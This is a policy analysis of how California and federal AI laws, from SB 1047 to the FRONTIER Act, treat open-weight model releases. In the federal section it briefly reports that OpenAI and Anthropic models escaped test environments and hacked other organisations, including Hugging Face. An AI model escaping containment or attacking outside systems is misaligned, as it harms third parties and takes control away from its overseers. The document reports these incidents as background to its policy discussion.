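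The final text would still have imposed no duties on the stranger, who spent less than $10 million. The original developer would have had to assess the model before release, record its tests, take reasonable care over safeguards for the model and its derivatives, and withhold the model if the risk was unreasonable. To hold the developer liable for the attack, the attorney general would have had to show that it had neglected a duty and that its model had materially enabled the attack. Calvin argues that a developer would not be responsible if the attacker could have built an equally dangerous model from scratch just as easily. The civil penalty for a first violation would have been at most 10% of the computing cost, or $15 million here, but the attorney general could also have sought damages, which had no such limit.

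A drafting problem complicates this answer. The final text counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost *more* than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a $2 million fine-tune is neither a derivative nor a new covered model. Thezvi assumes that the original developer is still responsible for all fine-tunes below $10 million, and a court might well have agreed, because the bill called for a liberal interpretation in line with its purposes. The attorney general could also have argued that the original model had materially enabled the attack, which would not require the modified copy to count as a derivative.

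### The opponents' case and the sponsors' replies

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, campaigned hardest against the bill. In June it published an open letter saying the bill would "stifle open-source AI" (Fortune, 2024). It also launched a website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The startup accelerator Y Combinator organised another letter, claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener called this "categorically false". The bill's only criminal penalty was for perjury, and the August amendments removed it.

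In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Lovely accuses Andreessen Horowitz of falsely claiming that the shutdown rule would kill open-source AI and that developers had to prove their models could not possibly be used for hazardous purposes. He is right that the firm overstated both points. But he goes too far in claiming that the bill "only ever asked for 'reasonable assurance'", since the February version exempted developers from its main duties only if they could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability.

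Meta, Google and OpenAI also opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Meta's position mattered particularly to startups because Meta gave them models they could not afford to train. According to Bloomberg Law, opponents' "ultimate fear" was that companies like Meta would close their models to reduce their liability. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist whose own AI startup had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024), argued in an op-ed that the bill was well-intended but would harm American innovation.

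The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that eight House Democrats from California urged Newsom in August to veto the bill if it passed. A separate August letter, on the website of the House Science Committee Democrats, predicted that developers' "natural response" to liability for others' misuse would be to stop open releases. It also warned of compulsory kill switches, although nearly two months earlier the Assembly committee had limited the shutdown rule to derivatives that developers controlled.

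The policy writer Dean Ball made the most detailed case, in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*. He asked readers to imagine a 1984 law that made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm people did with their machines. He argued that open-source software had flourished partly because its developers could disclaim liability. The final text of SB 1047 would have voided any contract term that waived liability for violations of the bill, so a standard open-source disclaimer would not have protected a developer who violated it. Ball thought that vague duties, judged by courts after a disaster, would come close to strict liability, under which a developer is liable even if it was careful.

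Wiener mainly replied that developers already faced liability. California law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to cause death, injury or property damage, and anyone harmed by a model of any size can sue. He argued that the bill clarified this duty for developers of a few very large models. He had also rejected proposals for licences, automatic liability and lawsuits by members of the public. He said the shutdown rule burdened open developers less than closed ones, because it stopped applying to a model once its developer published it.

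This reply is only partly convincing. Wiener himself called the law on AI developers' liability "new and unsettled". The bill would have settled part of it by expressly requiring original developers to take care over derivatives of their models made by strangers. Opponents could reasonably see that as a new burden even if the general duty of care already existed.

### Would developers have stopped publishing their best models?

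Ball mainly argues that the bill's liability rules would have made open release of future frontier models "challenging, if not impossible", although no clause banned such releases. Whether he was right depends on what a model could do after someone removed its safeguards.

A developer could have published a covered model that had no dangerous capability even after determined fine-tuning. It would have had to pay for tests and annual audits, and tell the attorney general each year how its precautions might fall short. Ball expected regulators to use these statements against open models. Even so, the compliance costs seem small for a company that had spent over $100 million on training.

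Ball's claim is much stronger for a model that could materially help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. A closed developer could argue that its control over access made the remaining risk reasonable. An open developer would not have had that control, but it could have left dangerous material out of the training data or published only a weaker version. If neither measure worked, the bill's final text would have prohibited release. The wording was the same for open and closed developers, but a closed developer could often have legally released an equally capable model.

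Between these cases are models whose dangers nobody can measure well, and the bill might have discouraged developers from releasing some that were safe. A developer earns little directly from copies that other people download, but might have had to pay hundreds of millions in damages if a jury later found its tests inadequate. Ball also objected that nearly all models can be tricked into giving "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, which he listed as a critical harm. He left out the rest of the definition, which also required mass casualties or $500 million of damage. Still, a developer would have had to weigh the possibility of such harm before publishing a model, without knowing how a court would judge its decision.

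These predictions can't be tested because the bill never became law. As written, it would have stopped open releases of models that were dangerous without their safeguards, and it might have deterred some others. It would have stopped open release at the frontier only if frontier models had such dangers. Ball took a similar view. He wrote that if capabilities became dangerous enough, something like the amended bill would be "among the lightest touch ways" to reduce the harm, but he did not think there was evidence yet. His deeper disagreement with the sponsors was about whether to legislate before there was such evidence.

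### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) does not mention open source, model weights, derivatives, shutdown or developers' liability.

He objected first to the bill's thresholds, which were based on cost and compute. He argued that covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model. It would apply strict standards to basic functions if a large system performed them, whether or not the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Finally, he wanted regulation to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and to keep pace with the technology.

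Newsom worried that the bill could curtail innovation. Open-source advocates had made that argument, but so had companies that kept their models closed, and it is unclear from his veto message which opponents influenced him. The veto is therefore poor evidence that open-source lobbying defeats AI safety laws. Newsom also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might need to legislate without Congress.

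Acting on his objections would also have had mixed consequences for open developers. Rules based on how people use AI would put more responsibility on the businesses that deploy models, which many open developers would welcome. But a law written to address his warning about small models could be far harder on open releases than SB 1047, because the $100 million threshold he criticised would have protected almost everyone who publishes weights.

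Newsom asked Li and other experts to help develop an alternative. According to the California State Senate, the working group she co-led published its report the following June, while Wiener was pursuing a successor bill, SB 53.

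## Open releases in later state laws

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It contains no open-source exemption. Open developers had less need of one because the law mainly requires companies to publish information, which they can do without controlling every copy of a model. On 30 September 2026 he signed SB 1000, which extended California's rules on labelling AI-generated media to small developers whom the legislature had previously spared. SB 1000 is therefore a better test than SB 53 of whether legislators will withdraw relief after granting it.

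### How disclosure replaced the duty of care

The experts Newsom appointed after the veto had a large part in the change. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025), legislators used the group's framework to write SB 53, and its recommendations put more weight on transparency and reducing risk than on penalising companies. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that Wiener rewrote the bill the month after the group's final report, adding a requirement that large developers publish their safety protocols. The group's leaders, including Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, welcomed the law as a move towards "trust but verify" in a joint statement in the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*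 (2025).

Opponents' arguments also changed. Meta, Google's parent company Alphabet and OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, saying they preferred uniform federal rules. Andreessen Horowitz had argued that SB 1047 would stifle open source, but its head of government affairs said that SB 53 had some thoughtful provisions and that the "biggest danger" was the precedent it set for states, rather than Congress, to lead on AI.

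Critics on the other side thought Wiener had given up too much. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened the law and that California had traded away safety and liability provisions, which were the ones open developers had feared most. SB 53 neither forbids the release of a dangerous model nor requires developers to be able to shut one down.

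### What SB 53 requires of an open developer

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer "deploys" such a model by making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing a model's weights therefore counts as deploying it, and no clause changes the developer's duties based on the model's licence.

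The law has two tiers. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Provision | Frontier developer below the revenue line | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a short report with each new model (intended uses, restrictions, languages, a way to make contact) | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
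| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks | No | Yes |
| Summarise risk assessments in the report on each new model | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The revenue threshold applies to open and closed developers alike, but it tends to favour companies that give their models away. Suppose a startup raises $2 billion from investors, spends most of it on computing and publishes the resulting model for free. Investment is not revenue, so the startup could train one of the most capable models in the world and be required to produce only the short report and incident reports. It would not face a civil penalty for failing to publish them. A closed competitor with the same model would probably reach the threshold sooner, because it would be selling access.

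Wiener and his colleagues also avoided duties that make no sense once weights are public. A large developer must describe in its framework how it protects "unreleased model weights" from theft and tampering, so the duty ends when the developer publishes them. The EU's equivalent requirement has no such limit. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Open developers often learn of incidents only from other people, so they may report them later.

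California's requirement that large developers follow their own frameworks comes closest to restricting open release. If a company commits in its framework not to publish the weights of any model that could help a novice build a biological weapon, and then publishes the weights of such a model, the attorney general can seek a penalty. But the law sets no minimum restrictions on release. Each company decides what its framework prohibits, and can relax it provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

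The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out cyberattacks in which people closely supervise the model, one of the main worries about open weights. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". If a criminal gang downloaded a model and closely supervised it while it attacked a power grid, the definition would not cover the attack, however much damage it did. Developers can assess that risk voluntarily, but the law does not require their frameworks to cover it.

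The law is stricter on marginal risk. A developer may disregard the risk from information only if people can already find it, in much the same form, in "a source other than a foundation model". So a developer can't excuse a model that explains how to culture a pathogen by pointing to a rival's open model that does the same. This partly answers the concern that many small additions to risk can grow into a large total, since one release can't lower the standard for the next.

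SB 53 has no rules about derivative models made by other people. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model does not seem to become a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing power "the person has used". Another clause makes this less clear, because it counts the original training run together with any fine-tuning that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". Read alone, that clause could count Meta's training compute toward a hobbyist's total. A more sensible reading is that it stops a company from splitting a single project into several runs below the threshold. The original developer's risk assessments should probably consider what strangers could do with the weights, since the law covers foreseeable risks from deployment, but the law lets the developer decide how to test for those risks.

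### Which models the law covers

A model with 500 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU would require its developer to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever the licence, but California's SB 53 would impose no obligations because its threshold is ten times the EU's. Most open-weight models fall below California's threshold, so for now SB 53 mainly binds developers of closed models.

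This relief comes from a coverage threshold, so any open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP will lose it without a repeal, but the threshold will still exclude models that become dangerous with less compute. The legislature wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may in future pose "significant catastrophic risk", and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Newsom had made a similar point about small models when he vetoed SB 1047.

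The law also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consult the open-source community, among others, and prefer definitions that outsiders can check. It cannot change the definitions itself. The review puts the question before the legislature each year, which makes it harder to forget, but the legislature does not have to act.

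New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315 respectively. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, was stricter than California's SB 53. Like SB 1047, it would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53, and the amendments replaced the prohibition with disclosure requirements. Open developers therefore lost little when other states passed laws after California's veto of SB 1047.

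### Removing a threshold in the California AI Transparency Act

California's SB 942, a law on AI-generated images, video and audio, passed in the same year as SB 1047 and was far less controversial. It applied to anyone who produced a generative AI system that was publicly accessible in California and had more than a million monthly visitors or users. These "covered providers" had to offer a free tool for checking whether their system had made a piece of content. They also had to put a "latent disclosure" in the content, a hidden mark that software can read to identify the provider, the system and the time of creation.

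The million-user threshold exempted small developers, whether their models were open or closed. It was hard to apply to open-weight models because nobody can count the people who run a downloaded model offline. Many open-weight image models probably fell outside the law, either because they had too few users or because nobody could show they had enough.

SB 1000 removed the user threshold. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the law now applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in the state. A student who publishes a fine-tuned image model that 300 people download would have had no obligations under the law in August 2026, but may now be a covered provider. SB 1000 limits the burden by letting providers refer users to someone else's checking tool and by dropping a requirement to offer users a visible label.

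The change shows that legislators can withdraw relief quickly. SB 942's duties began on 2 August 2026, and Newsom signed SB 1000 on 30 September, so the threshold applied for less than two months. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) recorded a Senate vote of 33 to 1 for the bill and no registered opposition. The bill took effect on signing, which in California requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

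But it is a weak test of whether an established exemption could be narrowed. Few developers can have come to rely on a threshold that had barely taken effect, and the bill removed requirements that larger companies disliked. The developers who lost most were small and scattered. The committee also described a harm that was already visible, which was that people had exploited open-source models to make fake nude images of real people, including children, more cheaply. A legislature asked to act on a catastrophe that had not yet happened would have less evidence to support doing so.

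### The dispute over revoking licences

Open-source companies did organise against another part of the bill. SB 942, as the California Legislature passed it in 2024, already required a provider to revoke a licence if it learned that the licensee had disabled the system's marking. This rule affected few open developers while the law covered only very popular systems. SB 1000 proposed to cover everyone, so the rule could affect anyone who published an image model.

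| Version | Developer's duty on learning that a licensee has made the system non-compliant | Licensee's duty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 942 (2024) | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | Stop using the system |
| Draft of SB 1000 (June 2026) | Terminate the licensee's authorisation within 72 hours | Stop using the system or making it available, including copies and modified versions |
| SB 1000 as enacted | Within 72 hours, either terminate the authorisation or notify the licensee | After notice, fix the system or stop using and sharing it within 96 hours, and report back |

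In June 2026 GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs, a developer of image models, in asking for amendments. The coalition's main objection was that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable, so a developer cannot withdraw one from a user who breaks a Californian rule. If developers could withdraw licences, everyone who builds on open software would have to worry that someone whose work they depend on might lose or withdraw permission. The coalition also thought the rule was unnecessary, because the law already covered people who modify and deploy AI systems. It preferred the EU's code of practice on transparency, under which developers can notify later users through their documentation. In its announcement, GitHub did not object to the removal of the million-user threshold.

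Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, thought GitHub and other AI companies were using free software as a cover for their commercial interests. *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* (Kühn, 2026) argues that the widely used AI systems are not free software, that most people use them through a proprietary service, and that GitHub had not named any system whose distribution the law would prevent.

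Kühn then argues that the licences themselves cause no conflict. Permissive licences such as MIT let people who redistribute software add their own terms, so a company could publish a model under MIT with an extra term that met California's requirements. Copyleft licences, which require modified versions to carry the same licence, are stricter about added terms. But the best known, the GNU General Public License (GPL), already provides for conflicts with other legal obligations by barring anyone who cannot satisfy both from passing the software on. The GPL also terminates when a user violates it, so in his view it is irrevocable only for people who comply.

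Kühn is right that an open licence does not excuse anyone from complying with a statute. His first argument is less convincing for models that people download. Black Forest Labs, for example, has published an image model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gave users an irrevocable licence to the weights. Kühn could fairly reply that the model is not free software without its training data, but the coalition's objection concerned the licence.

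His solutions would also have drawbacks for open developers. A developer who added a termination clause to the MIT licence would no longer be offering what most users consider an open-source licence, and might lose the EU exemption. Under the GPL, distribution must stop if there is a conflict, which is close to the outcome the coalition feared. Neither solution helps with copies that people have already received under an irrevocable licence.

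The enacted text gives each side part of what it wanted. A developer with an irrevocable licence can send a notice and leave the licence in place. The statute itself then requires the modifier to comply, which fits the coalition's argument that the law should deal with modifiers directly. But a general warning in the documentation is not enough, although it would have been under the EU approach. A developer who knows that a particular licensee has broken the rules must act within 72 hours, and must report the licensee to the attorney general unless the licensee confirms that it has fixed the system or stopped using it.

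The duty applies only when the developer knows of the change and can identify the licensee, and developers need not monitor anyone. These limits make the rule workable for open releases, but they also mean that the developer will usually owe no notice when someone anonymously downloads an image model and removes its marking. The rule should work best against businesses that build products on open models, since they are easier to identify.

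### Watermarks that users can remove

SB 1000 did not settle the harder problem of how openly released models can meet the requirement that a latent disclosure be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". A company that runs an image model on its own servers can add the disclosure before the user receives the picture. But users who run the model on their own computers can delete the program that adds it. The developer could instead train the model to put a hidden pattern in its pictures, but a user who trains the model further may weaken or erase that pattern.

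Providers must include the disclosure "to the extent technically feasible", according to The National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). Whether an open developer can comply depends on how that phrase is read. If it is read leniently, publishing the model with the best available marking switched on by default is enough. On a strict reading, a durable mark is feasible for anyone who keeps the weights private, so publishing them violates the requirement. The strict reading would come close to banning open-weight image, video and audio models in California.

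The lenient reading seems more likely to prevail. The Assembly committee described watermarking as in its infancy and noted that screenshot tools, file compression and image editors can remove the marks. If the law required marks that nobody could remove, closed developers would break it too. Legislators also negotiated at length over how open-source licensees should comply, which would have been pointless if publishing the weights were already unlawful. Still, a small developer may not want to rely on that argument. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* gives the penalty before the amendments as $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation.

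Under the lenient reading, the law would do little about deliberate misuse. Someone making fake nude images of a classmate would want to remove the mark, and an open model lets them do so. People who never change the default settings, probably the majority, would still produce labelled output. The law could also make unlabelled images look more trustworthy than they are, a danger that SB 1000's author, Senator Josh Becker, raised about visible labels.

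### Hosting sites from January 2027

California's AB 853, passed in 2025, prohibits hosting platforms from knowingly making available a generative AI system that does not place the required disclosures in the content it generates. The prohibition starts on 1 January 2027. It applies to websites and applications that let Californians download a system's source code or weights, whether or not they charge, so it would cover Hugging Face and GitHub.

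The hosting rule puts a duty on someone who still has control, because a hosting site can remove its own copy of a model. SB 1000 removes the million-user threshold, so the rule could apply to many more models.

Much will depend on the word "knowingly". A site cannot tell from a file of weights whether the model marks its output, and a model may rely on separate software to do it. If a site only has to act on specific, credible complaints, the rule resembles the practice of removing unlawful material after notice. If prosecutors consider it enough that a site is generally aware that many models lack marking, a cautious site might demand a declaration from every uploader or block Californian users. Small projects would then be burdened by a rule aimed at the site, and some would go unpublished even though their developers could have complied.

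### An exemption defined by licence terms

While removing the threshold in SB 1000, legislators were also writing a new exemption for open-source operating systems. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires operating systems to ask for a user's age at account setup and to pass an age range to apps. Volunteers who maintain versions of Linux, a family of free operating systems, objected that these versions often have no accounts and no central service that could do this.

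AB 1856 excludes anyone whose licence lets recipients copy, change and pass on the operating system or application. Tom's Hardware's *California lawmakers unanimously pass Linux exemption from age-verification law* reports that the Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 and that its author, Buffy Wicks, also wrote the original act. The Assembly agreed 69 to 0, according to CyberInsider (2026). Newsom had signed the bill by mid-September, according to Mondaq's *California’s 2026 Legislative Session Wraps* (2026).

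This is an exemption in the strict sense, unlike the thresholds in SB 53 and SB 942. The test is simple for a lawyer to apply, and it names no particular licence, so it will not go out of date when a new one appears. But it does not depend on whether the distributor could perform the age check. A volunteer project qualifies and, as worded, so does a large company that requires every customer to have an account, if its licence is permissive enough.

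The exemption is harder to apply to products that combine open and proprietary software. Valve, a games company, distributes SteamOS, a mostly open-source operating system, with its proprietary Steam program, and Tom's Hardware considers it unclear whether the exemption applies. An AI exemption worded the same way would regularly raise that question, since companies often publish a model's weights under an open licence but keep the app around it proprietary.

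## Open weights in US federal policy

Federal policy on open weights has come mainly from the executive branch, in a report, a plan, an order and a closed meeting, whereas California's legislature addressed open releases in statute. By December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of the frontier AI bills before it. The federal government has exempted open developers from few duties because it imposes few on any developer. So far, it has affected open releases mostly through the expectations it creates.

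### NTIA's advice to watch and wait

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study powerful models with widely available weights. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, collected 332 public comments and reported the following July. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), concluded that the evidence was not strong enough to show either that restrictions were needed or that they would never be needed.

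NTIA advised the government to monitor open models and prepare to act. For each risk, officials would choose warning signs to watch, the threshold at which each became worrying, and possible responses. They would consider intervening once a risk crossed its threshold and the marginal risk substantially outweighed the marginal benefit. The options included requiring a licence before release, letting the public use a model only on hosted services, and banning distribution altogether. NTIA wanted "significant evidence of risk" before the government took any of these steps, because they would burden everyone who builds on open models.

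An appendix sketches how this might work for weapons. Officials would track how hard the materials are to buy and how much expertise a person needs to build a weapon with a model's help, from a specialised doctorate down to the knowledge of an average adult. If a new model reduced the expertise needed from a doctorate to a bachelor's degree, but only licensed sellers stocked the materials, stricter checks on buyers might do more good than restrictions on weights. If local shops sold the materials, the case for restricting the weights would be much stronger.

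NTIA also wanted the government to measure the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining a capability and an open-weight model matching it. It reasoned that restrictions work best before any open model has the capability. If the runway is six months, officials have six months to test the closed model, decide whether the capability is dangerous and bring a rule into force.

This was a reasonable plan for avoiding restrictions that came too early or too late, but the agency left the hardest work, setting actual thresholds, to others. Its appendix was only a template. The agency also warned that, without better research and monitoring, the evidence for restricting a model might emerge only after someone had developed or released it. That is close to the fourth premise of the argument for settling terms early. The runway also offers no protection if an open developer reaches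 a dangerous capability first.

### From monitoring to promotion

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, promoted open models as useful to startups, researchers and organisations with sensitive data, and as strategically valuable if they became standard around the world. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers. The plan still called for the Commerce Department to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

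In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. Officials worked faster on the resulting safety framework because Anthropic had warned in April that its Mythos model was good at finding software vulnerabilities. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations.

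Officials met AI companies at the White House on 4 August to discuss the framework. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, reports that the officials told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not be subject to testing. Hess wrote that the exemption was for open-weight models made by US companies.

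The two accounts are compatible if the framework exempts all open-weight models, not only Chinese ones. Bloomberg's report supports this reading, because after the opening it mostly refers to open-weight models in general. It also calls the decision a setback for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wants mandatory government reviews of both open and proprietary models. An exemption for Chinese models alone would have achieved little, since Chinese developers were unlikely to volunteer for American tests. But Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and the administration had not published the framework and reportedly did not plan to, so the actual wording may be narrower.

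Secrecy makes this a poor way to set a release norm. Companies that attended the meeting may know whether the exemption ends at some level of capability, but a small open developer that was not invited has only press reports and is likely to conclude that the government does not expect to see its model before release.

### Reasons for leaving open models out

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, came closest to a public explanation. According to The Straits Times, he told a security conference in Las Vegas that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, which had a "tremendous role". He also said that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had been adopted. The second point is an argument against regulating any frontier model, so it gives no reason to treat open and closed models differently.

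Competition with China is a more specific reason. Chinese companies publish inexpensive models that come close to the best American ones, and American businesses are adopting them. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* that on 25 August, open-weight models handled 54% of the text passing through Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that connects developers to many models. It attributes the growing share of open-weight models mainly to Chinese ones. One service on one day is weak evidence about the whole market, but it shows that customers can switch easily. If federal rules burdened only American open models, some users would probably move to Chinese ones, and American companies would lose market share without anyone being safer.

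Supporters of open weights also argue that they save money, because a business can run a small specialised model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when it needs one. On security, they argue that outsiders can examine an open model and find its flaws, and that defenders can use it without asking permission. Hugging Face, for example, said in July that closed models' restrictions on cybersecurity work had forced it to use a Chinese open model to defend itself after an OpenAI model hacked it, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026).

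These are good reasons not to ban open weights, but much weaker reasons to leave open models out of voluntary testing. Testing delays a release a little, but it does not raise the model's price or keep it from researchers and defenders. Testing before release also matters most for open models, because their developers cannot withdraw them once they are published. The government can test a published model without anyone's permission, but by then it can do little more than warn people about the results.

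Developers of open-weight models could object that a voluntary review may not stay voluntary. Some officials have considered restricting these models, and a bad test result would give them grounds to do so. Developers could also object that reviews of American models would not cover Chinese ones. Both objections have some merit, but the second also applies to closed models, which the administration still wanted to review.

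Amodei's proposal would remove the difference by making reviews mandatory for everyone. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would benefit from rules that slowed free competitors. That is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, although Anthropic would also have to undergo the reviews.

### What the defenders of open weights ask for

The Little Tech Association, a group of more than 200 startups, wrote to Trump's science adviser and commerce secretary on 22 July to oppose an outright ban. It argued that cutting off foreign models could weaken American startups and hand the market to a few large companies, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Another group of companies also wrote to Washington that week.

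Nvidia, Microsoft and others published their own letter two days later. Early reports counted between two dozen and 32 signatories, but by 3 August there were more than 270, according to a figure that EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) attributes to Microsoft. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions that "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas".

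The signatories' other main request concerned distillation, training one model on another's outputs. American officials accuse Chinese developers of using it to copy closed models. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signatories consider distillation a common and legitimate technique, and want policymakers to distinguish it from unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models. They asked for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against theft instead of sweeping restrictions.

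A law requiring testing before release could be compatible with all of these requests. Thresholds like those NTIA suggested would be one way to decide when a restriction is no longer premature. Signing the letter did not commit a company to opposing all regulation. OpenAI signed it, although IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026) lists OpenAI among the companies lobbying for more restrictions.

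In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, similarly urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that businesses in many sectors benefit from them, partly through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

Politicians who otherwise support open weights disagree about Chinese models. On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation, described in Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal systems, government contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also found that no American open-weight models matched the Chinese ones on price and performance, and wanted stronger domestic alternatives.

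Procurement rules restrict which models the government and its contractors may use, but leave developers free to publish. This makes them easier to enforce than a ban on models that anyone can download, and such a ban could also conflict with free-speech protections. In Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, two policy analysts recommend procurement rules for roughly these reasons. But these rules do little to prevent catastrophic misuse, because criminal groups without government contracts can still download the models.

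### How the FRONTIER Act would treat open models

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most detailed federal proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July. The bill has no exemption for open-weight models. It borrows much of California's SB 53 but is stricter in several ways that matter to open developers.

| Provision | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
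|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
| Definition of a "large" developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
| Penalties for smaller frontier developers | No | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Cyberattacks that people closely supervise | Not covered | Covered if the model helps make or release a "cyber weapon" |
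| Who can change the compute threshold | Legislature | Congress, or the Commerce Department if it raises the threshold |

The startup in the SB 53 example, which spends most of its $2 billion on computing and gives its model away, would meet the spending test but would not count as "large" until its revenue over three years passed $50 million. Until then, it would have to publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents. After that, it would also need a framework for managing catastrophic risk and an annual outside audit.

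Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act also treats publishing weights as a risk of its own. The bill lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. In that case, a company that had offered a model through an app for six months and then decided to release the weights would have to publish a new report by the day of the release. SB 1047's sponsors had asked developers to consider what others might do with the weights, while the FRONTIER Act identifies the decision to open a model as a time to reassess risk.

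The definition of catastrophic risk may contain a loophole for developers of open models. It covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available". A developer could argue that any help an existing open model already gives is publicly available, so its own model adds nothing. Another clause, much like the one in SB 53, supports the opposite reading because it does not count AI models as public sources. A court would have to decide how to reconcile the two clauses.

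### Emergency orders and published weights

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would take effect as soon as officials served it on the developer and could last up to 45 days. Final orders would last 90 days and could be renewed. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

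The secretary could limit an order to particular "channels of access", so the department could forbid a company to publish a model's weights while letting it keep offering the model through its own service. NTIA had this kind of narrow restriction in mind. Because Congress would have granted the power in advance, officials could use it in the time available.

An order would be much less useful after the model's weights were published. The bill extends orders to fine-tuned versions of a model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. That last group might include a hosting site that kept distributing the weights for the developer after learning of the order, but probably not a stranger who had downloaded a copy and was modifying it independently.

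The power therefore depends on the secretary learning of the danger before release, which the bill does not guarantee. A developer may publish its report on the same day as the model. Only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years must hire a government-licensed organisation, which would alert the secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A well-funded open developer with little revenue could publish a dangerous model before Commerce had seen any test results.

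The exclusivity clause would make this gap harder to fill, because these orders would become the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export rules for that purpose, as they did with Anthropic's models in June.

### Thresholds and preemption

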